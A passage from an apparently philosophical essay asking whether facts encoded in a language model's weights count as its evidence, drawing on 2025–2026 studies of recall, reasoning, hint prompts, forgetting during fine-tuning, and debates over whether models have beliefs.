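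Weatherson's treatment of Hugh makes the problem worse. Hugh did come by the mountains, and if that fact were still part of his evidence, it would show that the guardians had left his memory alone. It would remove his reason for doubt, just as Sati's choice of Vegemite is supposed to remove hers. Weatherson insists that Hugh's reason for doubt prevents the fact from counting as evidence, but he admits that he can't yet explain why doubts about memory should do this if memory only preserves evidence and isn't a source of it. His verdicts on Hugh and Sati therefore depend on a distinction he has yet to explain, although the objection doesn't refute his view.

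Even if Weatherson is right about Sati, his view may not help the doctor much. On his view, if the article gave her knowledge that the drugs are dangerous together, that fact became part of her evidence, and its probability on her evidence is now 1, higher than any of the three answers. But she was only 0.90 confident because the article might have been wrong, so she probably didn't know. Weatherson discusses a man who was misled by a hacked browser into believing that the Houston Astros won in 2005, and who has forgotten why he believes it. The man's only remaining evidence seems to be his apparent memory, though Weatherson isn't happy with that result. If the doctor is in a similar position, her probability should again be about 0.62.

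## What language models store and what they can recall

A language model that recommends drug A to someone taking drug B may have no information in its weights about the danger of combining them, or it may have stored that information and failed to recall it. Ordinary tests mark the answer wrong in either case. In 2026 several groups of researchers tried to tell the two cases apart, mostly by giving models extra help and seeing which errors went away.

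### Tests of encoding and recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, collected 2,150 facts from the openings of Wikipedia articles, which developers very probably use for training. They had a language model write ten questions about each fact. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The questions were of three kinds:

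- Two tested encoding. In one, the model received the article up to the words "along with bassist" and had to continue it. In the other, it received the same passage with a question asking for the bassist's name.
- Four tested knowledge, without the passage. Two asked, in different words, which bassist formed Love and Money with the former members of Friends Again. The other two reversed the question and asked which band Paterson formed with them.
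- The last four were multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

Each model answered every question eight times, and a second model graded the answers. The grade for a question was

correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers),

which leaves out the few answers that were too vague to judge. A model passed a question if its grade was above 0.5. Calderon and colleagues say that a model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tests, and that it knows the fact if it passes all four knowledge questions. They never allowed thinking in the encoding tests, because a model might then work out the answer from other facts. "Know" is only a label for these results here, and a model can earn it whether or not it has beliefs.

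### Results for thirteen models

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI. The strongest, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without thinking. With thinking, they still could not recall 11–12%. Both companies have since released newer models, so these figures may not describe the best systems now available.

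Making a model larger improved its encoding of facts more than its recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion weights failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the one with 27 billion failed to encode 23%. But the share of facts that a model encoded and couldn't recall grew with size, reaching 40% when the model answered without thinking.

Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. It could directly recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Earlier researchers had usually taken errors about rare facts as a sign that models had never stored them. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data, which outsiders can't inspect.

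The definitions account for some of the difference between encoding and knowledge, because it is easier to pass one test out of two than four out of four. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of passing any question about a fact, with or without the passage, and its results on different questions are independent. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 of them, even though the passage made no difference. In practice, results on questions about the same fact are not independent, so the definitions must create a smaller gap than this.

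Reversed questions also lower the scores. GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, but both reversed questions for only 74%. When models could choose from a list, however, they did about as well or better on reversed questions. A more cautious estimate would use only the forward questions, which ask for the same answer as the encoding tests. GPT-5 still failed at least one of these for about 17% of the facts it encoded. Faulty questions could explain a few of these failures. The researchers reviewed 237 facts on which the leading models had all failed some question, and removed 43. When they checked another 50 difficult facts, they found errors in three.

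### Storage or a good guess

The passage in the encoding tests may help a model guess the answer. An article that breaks off after "Drug A taken with drug B is" has few plausible endings, and articles seldom mention a pair of drugs just to say that they are safe together. A model that had never encountered the warning might well write "dangerous". Bobby Paterson's name is much harder to guess, because nothing about the other members of the band suggests it. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts like the drug warning by instructing a model to reject any answer that was trivial or easy to guess from the passage.

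We can estimate how much guessing it would take to explain their results. Let s be the share of facts that a model has really stored, and g the share of the other facts that it can guess from the passage. The tests will then report that it encodes

s + (1 − s) × g.

Suppose the reported figure is 0.96 and the model directly recalls 0.70 of the facts. If it can guess half of the facts it hasn't stored, then s, the share it has stored, is 0.92, so it has still stored many facts that it doesn't recall. For guessing to explain the whole gap, s would have to be 0.70 and g would have to be 0.26 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.87. A model is very unlikely to guess 87% of the names, dates and places it never stored. The smallest Gemma model completed at most about 15% of the facts when given the same passages, so the passages alone can't make the answers easy to guess, though stronger models are no doubt better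 at guessing.

A passage can also help a model both guess and recall. For example, it might rule out most other bassists, so that a faint association with Paterson is enough for the model to answer correctly. Passing the test then shows that the weights contain something about the fact, but perhaps not enough to answer the question without the passage. Researchers could measure guessing alone with passages about events after a model's training, since it can't have stored those.

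The high rates of encoding may also be specific to Wikipedia, whose facts are fairly prominent. A warning that appeared once in an obscure medical journal may be much less likely to end up in a model's weights.

### How thinking helps

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues classed as encoded but not directly known, and at most about 20% of the facts the models had not encoded. It helped most where direct recall was worst. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

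The models trained to think gave the right answer more consistently when they used thinking. More varied answers would make one of the eight more likely to be right by luck, but they can't explain this consistency. The Gemma models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, became less consistent. Models might instead be inferring the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues can't rule this out, since a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need. They prefer the explanation that thinking helps recall, because their questions don't require a chain of reasoning.

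Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked at how this works in three models that can run with thinking on or off. They drew up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one was correct. If each answer independently has a probability p of being right, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An answer with a probability of only 0.02 has an 87% chance of turning up in 100 attempts, so this measure can find facts that a model almost never produces. But lucky guesses also count as successes. A model that picked at random from 20 possible years would name the right one at least once in 100 attempts more than 99% of the time. Thinking raised the success rate for all three models and almost doubled it for one. It also helped when the models had a single attempt, so the extra attempts can't fully explain the improvement.

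To find out whether the content of the thinking mattered, Gekhman and colleagues replaced it with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the benefit came partly from the extra computation that a longer text allows. But accuracy fell when the filler became very long, and no length of filler did as well as real thinking.

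The rest of the benefit seems to come from recalling related facts. The researchers extracted the facts a model had mentioned while thinking and deleted any statement that linked the answer to the question. With thinking turned off, the model did considerably better when given the remaining facts than when given meaningless text of similar length. For example, Gemini first gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly after receiving its own list of the first nine.

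A model that goes through a patient's medicines before recommending a drug might benefit in the same way, if what it writes about them is true. When all the facts Gemini mentioned were correct, 41.4% of its final answers to the first set of questions were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was false. For the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, but even among attempts at the same question, those containing false facts did worse.

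In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four reasoning models and found that, by default, the models don't reason in the way that best helps them recall what they have stored. They also found that further training can improve this reasoning.

### Training a model to recall

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recall facts without any thinking. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers to a question, a program rewards the correct ones, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. They removed every test question about a fact that appeared in training, so that training wouldn't simply teach the models the test answers.

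On the Natural Questions benchmark, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for a Llama model, from 22.8% to 36.9% for an OLMo model and from 21.4% to 34.1% for a Qwen model. Ordinary training on the correct answers changed accuracy by less than 3 points in each case. This suggests that the models did not just learn what kind of answer the benchmark expects, such as a full date instead of a year, because ordinary training should have helped with that too.

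Before the training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question from every model. They then looked at the questions for which a model's most likely answer had originally been wrong. If the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, reinforcement learning fixed the error about 52% of the time. If it had never appeared, the training still fixed 6–13% of the errors. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has about a 28% chance of never appearing in 128 samples, which helps explain the second figure. A model can therefore be able to recall a fact even if none of the samples contain it.

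With 256 attempts, the original models did almost as well as the trained ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training mostly moved correct answers from the bottom of a model's list of possibilities to the top, and did not add new facts. Some of the original models' correct answers in those attempts must have been lucky guesses, but luck doesn't explain why training on one set of facts improved direct answers about another.

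The training did not consistently improve results on SimpleQA, a harder benchmark on which the models initially answered only about 4–5% of questions correctly. They may have produced correct answers too rarely for the rewards to have much effect. The models were also fairly small and may never have encoded most of the facts.

### Supplying the start of an answer

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it after hearing its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried something similar with 16 models whose weights are publicly available. They supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. A token is the word or word fragment that a model produces in one step. They counted only questions whose answers had at least two tokens, since otherwise the hint would be the whole answer.

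The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions, and between 40% and 50% for all but the three weakest models. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. In further checks on Llama models, a plausible but wrong token also lowered accuracy, and a generic opening phrase made no difference. So something about the correct token must cause the improvement.

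But a correct first token also reveals part of the answer. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without having known it. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions that had the same type of answer, such as a place or a date, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's. They compared first tokens to which the model had assigned about equal probability, when neither question's correct first token was among its leading candidates. If the hint only narrowed down the possibilities, the model should have continued from either token with equal confidence. Four models continued more confidently from the correct token on 60–67% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

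This is good evidence that the weights often contain more about the answer than the model's first choice suggests. The preference is modest, though, and doesn't show that every error corrected by a hint was a failure to recall a stored fact. Step-by-step reasoning without the hint provides some further support. Of the errors that the hint corrected, a Llama model with 8 billion weights also solved 77% this way at least once in 16 attempts, and the version with 70 billion weights solved 62%.

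This method can improve a model's answers only if the user already has the correct ones. The smaller Llama model gained little when it tried 36 possible first characters and chose the most promising continuation, because it was usually most confident about its own wrong start.

### Facts lost in further training

Training a model on new material can make it stop answering questions it used to answer correctly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, but the model sometimes still stores the old facts. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng et al., 2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for cases in which a model keeps the underlying knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

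*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a particularly clear case. The researchers trained a small network on the hometowns, employers and other details of two groups of invented people, A and B. Group A's details came from one half of the possible cities, companies and so on, and group B's came from the other half. They then trained the network only on new people whose details came from B's half. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed almost at once and then partly recovered, although the network never saw those facts again. The recovery must have relied on something that the further training had left in the weights. Recall then declined slowly and did not recover again.

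To explain this, Palit and colleagues examined the scores that the network gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. For each old fact a, they divided the change in these scores since the start of the new training into two parts:

change in scores = c + vₐ.

Here c is the average change for all of group A's facts of the same kind, such as hometowns, and vₐ is the remaining change for fact a. Suppose the network originally gave Boston a score of 8 as Ann's hometown and gave Denver 5. If the new training adds 4 to every city in Denver's half, Denver's score rises to 9 and passes Boston's. The network still has the information that favors Boston, and subtracting the 4 points puts Boston first again. When the researchers subtracted c from the real scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The collapse therefore came from the shared change,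 which hid the old facts, and the slow decline came from the separate changes to individual facts, which gradually erased them.

A similar pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. When it was trained further on invented people with randomly chosen details, its recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered, but after training on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered by itself. Removing a single direction of change from each weight update restored recall of most of the old facts in that case too, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

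Palit and colleagues report that once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on the new ones. This is good evidence that the edit does more than partly restore the old weights by undoing some of the new training, though they tested only one pretrained model, which was small.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes a fast suppression of behavior from a slow change in a network's internal representations, using an artificial grammar. The researchers gave a network the beginning of a sequence written partly with rules that later training had removed. At the highest level of the grammar, the network usually continued with a rule it had kept. Prompting a network with suppressed material therefore does not always bring that material back.

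Facts can also be hard to use from the moment a model learns them. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a Qwen model twenty invented facts one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Models trained on repetitions of such a sentence could often state the fact but not use it, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. Training on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, largely closed this gap.

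The model also retained far more when it learned every fact from varied examples. After the twentieth fact, it answered 46% of questions about the earlier ones correctly, compared with only 1% when it learned by repetition. Retention depended on how the researchers taught the later facts. In a separate experiment, using varied examples for ten later facts raised accuracy on an earlier one by 37.6 points, while using them for the earlier fact itself had no clear effect.

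O'Neill and colleagues then looked for traces of the facts the model no longer gave in its answers. They measured the log probability it assigned to a sentence stating each fact. For example, if this rose from −40 to −10 when the model learned the fact and later fell to −19, the model would have kept 70% of the increase. In 54 cases where a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact, the median share it had kept was 69%.

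Other researchers have found traces by reading a network's internal states. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) reports that a correct answer can reappear in the middle layers of a model that developers have trained to forget it. Neither kind of trace shows that the whole fact has survived. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of private information in language models, notes more generally that a model's failure to produce something directly doesn't show that training deleted it or that it remains intact. The Qwen model may still assign the sentence about Zorvathine a much higher probability than it did before training, yet have lost whatever it would need to answer a question about what happens when the metal gets cold.

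## Whether facts encoded in weights count as evidence at hand

If the doctor's warning about drugs A and B is part of her evidence while she measures a patient's blood pressure, one might expect a warning encoded in a language model's weights to be part of the model's evidence while it writes about headaches. The argument would run:

1. A person's stored beliefs are part of her evidence even while she isn't thinking about them.
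2. Facts encoded in a model's weights play the same role in the model as stored beliefs play in a person.
3. Therefore, encoded facts are part of the model's evidence even when they don't appear in its context.

This argument is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any one philosopher, but its second premise resembles a remark by Chalmers (2025) in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Chalmers suggests that a network would encode its occurrent attitudes in its activations and its stored ones in its weights. Even if any stored beliefs a network had would be in its weights, it doesn't follow that everything in the weights is a stored belief. Similarly, the doctor's brain contains all of her beliefs, but it also contains the plots of films she has seen.

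The first premise is also open to dispute. The narrow view rejects it, though that view has trouble explaining what people know while they sleep. The wide view accepts it without restriction, which implies that Sara has evidence about the weather on a day when she was three. The premise is most plausible if it covers only beliefs that a person could bring to mind fairly easily. With that restriction, the argument covers only facts that a model recalls fairly easily, not the puzzling ones, which it has encoded but can't recall. So even if the second premise is true, the argument doesn't show that everything encoded in the weights is evidence.

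### Whether models have beliefs

If a system can't believe, disbelieve or suspend judgment, it has no attitudes for evidence to justify. The second premise therefore depends partly on whether models have beliefs, and philosophers disagree about this.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because developers train models to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs the models have are about statistical correlations between tokens. If so, a model that has encoded the drug warning has evidence about which words tend to follow "Drug A taken with drug B is" in texts, rather than evidence about the drugs. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that interpretivism, the view that to have a mental state is to be interpretable as having it, credits artificial systems with too many mental states.

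Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, think it is a fallacy to infer that models only predict tokens because developers first train them to do that. Developers later train them for other purposes, and describing what a system learned from doesn't fully describe what it does. One of their examples is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its activations, and when they changed the activations for one square, the network's next move suited the altered board. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, similarly argues that language models' behavior depends partly on internal representations, not just memorization. But Othello is a small, closed world, and Millière and Buckner say it is more controversial whether language models represent the real world in this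 way.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys a range of theories of belief and concludes that almost all allow language agents, which are systems built around a language model, to have beliefs. One exception is a form of dispositionalism that requires believers to be disposed to have conscious experiences. Schwitzgebel's account gives such dispositions a central place, so a model without experiences would match his stereotype of a believer only partly, however well it answered questions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) replies to critics who think we are simply projecting minds onto chatbots, and concludes that their main arguments tend to assume what they set out to prove. This leaves open whether models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similar position, answering several sceptical challenges but saying that the data are not decisive.

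Chalmers proposes to avoid part of the dispute by speaking of "generalized" propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal. An argument about evidence could use this broader notion, but it would show only that a model has something like evidence for something like a belief. That may be enough for deciding how to use the model.

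One can also test whether attributing beliefs helps to predict what models do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case, they asked for 16 different outputs, such as a probability, a decision or a response to a bet. They then inferred a single number z, between 0 and 1, from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula can be written in terms of odds:

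odds of choosing yes = k × (z ÷ (1 − z))ᵇ,

where k and b describe how the model responds to that kind of request. If k is 1 and b is 4, a belief of 0.6 gives a 0.84 probability of choosing yes, while a belief of 0.4 gives only 0.16. For the most capable models, predictions like this ranked the actual outputs correctly about 80–95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

These results are good evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models can be useful. But Smolin and Wilder supplied the patient's details or the game's transcript in the context every time. They didn't test whether a model consistently uses a fact encoded in its weights when the context doesn't mention that fact.

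Researchers disagree more about stored facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, credits a model with a belief only if its answers stay consistent across related questions. It reports that larger models pass this check more often. It also cites an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues as evidence that models use an encoded fact consistently. They edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But Chalmers describes later work in which the edited fact proved fragile, since the model did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. However, an edit may leave a weaker trace than ordinary training does.

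Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like. In Millière and Buckner's summary, the state should track the truth, fit logically with the model's other states, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide what the model produces. A fact that a model produces only when continuing the original article is likely to fail the last condition in most conversations. The case for model belief is therefore strongest for facts that a model uses in many tasks, whereas the argument from stored belief relies on it most for facts that a model rarely uses.

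### Stored beliefs and readiness to form them

Audi distinguishes a stored belief from a disposition to believe. A model might state that drugs A and B are dangerous together because training on the article encoded the warning, or it might infer the danger from what it has encoded about how the body breaks down each drug. The warning could be a stored belief only in the first case.

Calderon and colleagues try to separate encoded facts from inferred ones by testing for encoding with thinking turned off. When a model fails their encoding tests for a fact but answers questions about it correctly after thinking, they classify the result as "inference without encoding". They acknowledge that their tests may have missed some encoded facts. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a fact is encoded either, because a network can make some inferences without writing intermediate text.

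Even a perfect test of this kind wouldn't show that the model had stored a belief. A woman may remember a film's claim that the moon landings were faked without believing it or being at all disposed to believe it. A claim encoded in a model's weights could likewise be neither a stored belief nor a disposition to believe.

Audi's account removes one objection to the second premise. He thought a belief could go straight into storage, so we can't conclude that a model has no stored belief about the drug warning just because it never consciously considered the warning.

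### Otto's four conditions

Clark and Chalmers's conditions are useful here because they were meant for information kept outside a brain. Their paper is about Otto and his notebook, and none of the conclusions below comes from it.

The first condition was constancy, which Otto's notebook meets because he rarely acts without consulting it when its information is relevant. A model's weights are more constant than any notebook, since the model can't produce a word without them. But a model can use its weights to recommend drug A to someone taking drug B without recalling the warning they encode against combining the two. A fact that the model seldom recalls therefore fails the condition, even though the weights as a whole meet it.

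The second condition was that Otto can get the information directly and without difficulty. Only some encoded facts meet this condition. A model can easily recall the capital of France, but it often needs to reason first to recall facts from little-read Wikipedia pages.

The third was that Otto automatically endorses what he reads. Models often seem to do something similar. Gekhman and colleagues found that false statements in a model's thinking tended to go with wrong final answers, which suggests that models rely on what they have written whether or not it is true. But what a model relies on also depends on the request. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a user asks for a story in which A and B are safe together, a model may write one, but the story is not evidence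 of what the model would advise a patient.

The fourth condition, past endorsement, is the hardest to satisfy. During its initial training, a model learns to predict the next word of a passage, whether the passage comes from a medical journal or a hoax. Later training comes closer to endorsement. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training on human preferences selects internal states partly for producing factually accurate answers. This resembles endorsing a policy of telling the truth more than it resembles accepting the warning about A and B, since the later training may never mention either drug.

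Clark and Chalmers left open whether belief requires past endorsement. If it does, few encoded facts clearly count as a model's beliefs, but if it doesn't, facts that a model recalls easily and relies on may count.

### Fictions, errors and contradictions

Training encodes more than facts. A model can reproduce details from fiction, such as where Sherlock Holmes lived and what the characters in a long-running television series did to one another, as well as common errors and both sides of many disputes.

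Suppose the model's training data included both an old leaflet saying drugs A and B are safe together and the later article saying they are dangerous. The model might complete each passage correctly every time. If everything it has encoded were part of its evidence, that evidence would include a claim and its denial, and it would be hard to say which attitude fits the evidence. Feldman's account avoids this by requiring evidence to be acceptable as well as available. Calderon and colleagues deliberately tested only true claims, so their results can't show which encoded claims are acceptable.

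Chalmers similarly argues that interpreting a network's internal states takes more than finding which propositions it represents, because it might represent the same proposition as a belief, a goal or a supposition. An encoding test shows that a model can produce a sentence in the right place, but gives little evidence about which of these attitudes, if any, the model has toward the proposition.

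People also remember novels, rumors and claims they reject. Frise argues that nothing about a stored human memory marks it as believed, and that people endorse it only after retrieving it. If he is right, people and models are more alike in this respect than they seem. But this doesn't help the argument from stored belief, because its first premise relies on people's stored beliefs, and Frise argues that people have few or none.

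Suppose instead that people do store some things as believed. The obvious candidate for something comparable in models is consistent use. If a model relies on the article whenever it gives medical advice, but on the leaflet only when it continues the leaflet, it would be reasonable to say that it accepts the article's claim. We would have no such reason to say that it accepts the leaflet's.

### Between runs and across conversations

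When nobody is using a model, its weights are numbers in a file, and nothing corresponds to having a thought in mind. People also have no thoughts in mind during dreamless sleep. On Schwitzgebel's account, a man who has momentarily blacked out can still believe there is beer in his fridge, although he won't offer any to a guest while unconscious. If a sleeping doctor can retain her evidence, inactivity alone can't prevent a model from having evidence.

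A more important difference is that the same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once. A model may be explaining the danger of combining drugs A and B in one conversation while recommending A to someone taking B in another, which makes it unclear whether the model has recalled the warning. People can be inconsistent from one hour to the next, but a person doesn't normally hold several conversations at once with a separate memory for each.

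Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users interact with virtual entities, each bound to the memory of a particular conversation, and not with the abstract model. He credits these entities with "quasi-beliefs", a term that avoids claiming they really believe anything. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) argues that it is plausible that the characters models simulate can have minds. Jonathan Birch rejects this, partly because several models may help to simulate one character in a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder give a practical reason to distinguish the model from its individual conversations. They let a model reason about a case for a while, then continued from that point several times and compared the resulting beliefs. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully during reasoning,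 so it can be useful to treat a particular run as having beliefs that the model in general does not.

If evidence belongs to the entity in a conversation, the weights are like a notebook shared by thousands of Ottos. A fact in the notebook may be easy for one Otto to find and hard for another, depending on what each conversation already contains. It then makes little sense to ask whether the fact is part of "the model's" evidence without specifying a conversation. And if Birch is right, a simulated character can't have beliefs for evidence to justify, so anyone who still wants to talk about evidence would have to assign it to something else.

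### How the wording of a request matters

Calderon and colleagues found that wording had no significant effect on whether a model recalled a fact, in 104 statistical tests comparing questions that stayed close to the Wikipedia text with more natural rewordings. Recall depended more on whether the question reversed the order of the original statement and whether the context resembled the original article. A request can therefore affect recall a great deal even when its choice of words does not. The questions were all short and about single facts, so the tests don't show what happens when the relevant detail is buried in a long request.

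The wording of a question may also affect how firmly a model holds a belief. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) studied models that received information in their context, such as the rate at which something happens. Two questions to which a Bayesian would give the same answer led the models to treat the rate very differently. With one question, no further evidence changed it, but with the other it counted for as much as 54 observations. Suppose the stated rate was 70% and the next 18 observations all went the other way. A rate with that weight would fall to

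(0.7 × 54) ÷ (54 + 18) = 0.525.

This finding is about information in the context, and models may handle facts in their weights differently. But it shows that identical answers can come from beliefs of very different strength, so a correct answer alone doesn't establish how well the model's information supports it.

Human recall depends on the question in much the same way. Jack can say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H when asked where she lives, but not when asked who lives in 23-H. If such failures ruled out stored belief, people would have far fewer stored beliefs than we suppose.

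### One fact and eight answers

Suppose a model's training data included an article saying that Edith Ransome designed the Corvane lighthouse. The fact and the following results are invented:

- Given the article up to the designer's name, the model supplies "Edith Ransome" in 8 of 8 attempts.
- Asked who designed the lighthouse, with thinking turned off, it gives her name in 1 of 8 answers.
- Asked the same question with thinking turned on, it gives her name in 7 of 8 answers.

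The model has encoded the fact by Calderon and colleagues' standards. If it does equally well on their other questions about the lighthouse, it knows the fact only with thinking. The difference is unlikely to be luck, even with only eight answers, because if thinking had no effect, the eight correct answers among the sixteen would split this unevenly only about 1% of the time.

Feldman, McCain and Perrine were writing about people and animals, so these verdicts are inferences from their definitions:

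| View | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Not evidence unless the fact becomes active | Evidence once the model recalls it while thinking |
| Moderate, requiring a disposition | Not evidence | Evidence, if thinking counts as reflection |
| Moderate, requiring an ability to reflect | Evidence only if the model can start thinking by itself | Evidence, if thinking counts as reflection |
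| Moderate, allowing others to direct attention | Evidence only if turning thinking on counts as directing attention | Evidence |
| Wide | Evidence | Evidence |

The narrow view needs an account of what a model has "in mind". That could include everything in the context, since the model is processing all of it. If Chalmers is right that occurrent attitudes are in the activations, a fact might also become active without appearing in any text. In some of the seven failed answers, the network may have briefly given Ransome's name a high score before producing another. The fact's absence from the context therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't have it in mind.

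On the wide view, the fact is evidence throughout, just as Sara's memory is. If we applied this view to everything encoded in the weights, the drug leaflet would also count as evidence, unless we added an acceptability condition.

The moderate verdict depends on whether thinking is part of the model's ordinary operation. McCain asks what a person is disposed to bring to mind when she reflects, and a model that thinks before answering does something that at least resembles reflection. Several of the models Calderon and colleagues tested think by default. It is natural to say that such a model is disposed to recall the designer, and that turning thinking off interferes with this disposition. For a model that normally answers at once, the rate of 1 in 8 describes its disposition better.

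This has the odd consequence that a company can change what evidence a model has by changing a setting, without changing its weights. But something similar is true of people. A doctor who has five minutes to consider a prescription can recall more than one who must decide in ten seconds, even if both have stored the same information. The moderate view was designed to allow for such differences.

McCain's definition doesn't specify how much thinking to allow. Suppose a model is asked who designed a lighthouse, and it answers correctly 1 time in 8 with no thinking, 3 times in 8 after 100 tokens, and 7 times in 8 after 1,000. If being disposed to recall something means recalling it more than half the time, the fact becomes evidence somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tokens. A different threshold would move that point, and the definition doesn't set one. With enough thinking, the model might also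 list every lighthouse designer it can name until one seems right. That is closer to a doctor going through everything she has ever read about headache drugs than to ordinary reflection.

The ability version also raises the question of who starts the thinking. A model with thinking turned off is in a position like Hal's, since a user or company has to turn thinking on. Even a model that could decide when to think would have to detect that its first answer was unreliable. Calderon and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem. They found that the leading models could recall 10–20% of the facts only with thinking turned on.

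Whether we call the fact evidence also has little effect on when the model should answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs 1, and saying "I don't know" is worth 0. With thinking off, the expected value of giving whatever answer comes out is

1/8 × 1 − 7/8 × 1 = −0.75.

It is 0.75 with thinking on. The model should decline to answer in the first case, even if, on the wide view, its evidence includes the designer's name.

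### Special prompts, further training and Sara

Some encoded facts appear only if a user provides an unusual prompt or a developer trains the model further. Such facts resemble Sara's memory of the rain, which she could recall only after years of therapy. That memory isn't available to her now, just as an answer that requires more training isn't available to the present model. Further training also changes the weights, whereas Sara would remain the same person after therapy, so in one respect the case for counting these facts as evidence at hand is weaker for the model than for Sara.

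The evidence of storage is clearer for Yang and colleagues' models than for Sara. Therapy might have constructed her eventual recollection, whereas the models improved on facts that the additional training had left out, so many of those facts were probably in the weights already. But storing the facts doesn't mean that the models had them available before the training.

Special prompts differ in how much they reveal. A request to list a patient's medicines and recall what is dangerous to combine with each is much like a colleague's general reminder, so it seems fair to count what the model then recalls as available. Supplying the first token of the answer is more like giving Margo the start of her telephone number. The passages in Calderon and colleagues' encoding tests fall between the two. They don't contain the answer, but at a median length of 100 words they give the model far more to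 work with than an ordinary question does. A user who had the first half of the lighthouse article would usually have the second half too, and could read the designer's name there.

On the moderate view, the 8 completed articles show only that the model has probably stored something that thinking could help it recall, and they don't make the fact part of the model's evidence for the direct question.

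### Whether Kate's case helps

Kate can't recall the year of Queen Elizabeth's death during an exam but guesses it correctly, and most people think she still knows it. Her case might seem to support counting facts that a model has encoded but can't produce as evidence at hand. The model's one correct direct answer about the lighthouse resembles Kate's guess, since a model with no information about the designer would be very unlikely to name Edith Ransome by chance.

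However, Kate's panic is temporary, and a model with ordinary weights doesn't recover as she does. If the model gives the right answer in 1 of 8 attempts today, it will do about as well tomorrow under the same conditions. Schwitzgebel suggests that we excuse a failure confined to a narrow range of circumstances. Turning thinking off in a model that normally thinks might be such a circumstance. But if a model fails in nearly all its ordinary conversations, its failure is more like that of the doctor who forgets the warning at every appointment for ten years.

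Palit and colleagues' small network is a better parallel to Kate. Its recall of old facts collapsed during further training and then partly recovered. Someone who thinks Kate knows the date during the exam has some reason to say the network retained those facts during the collapse.

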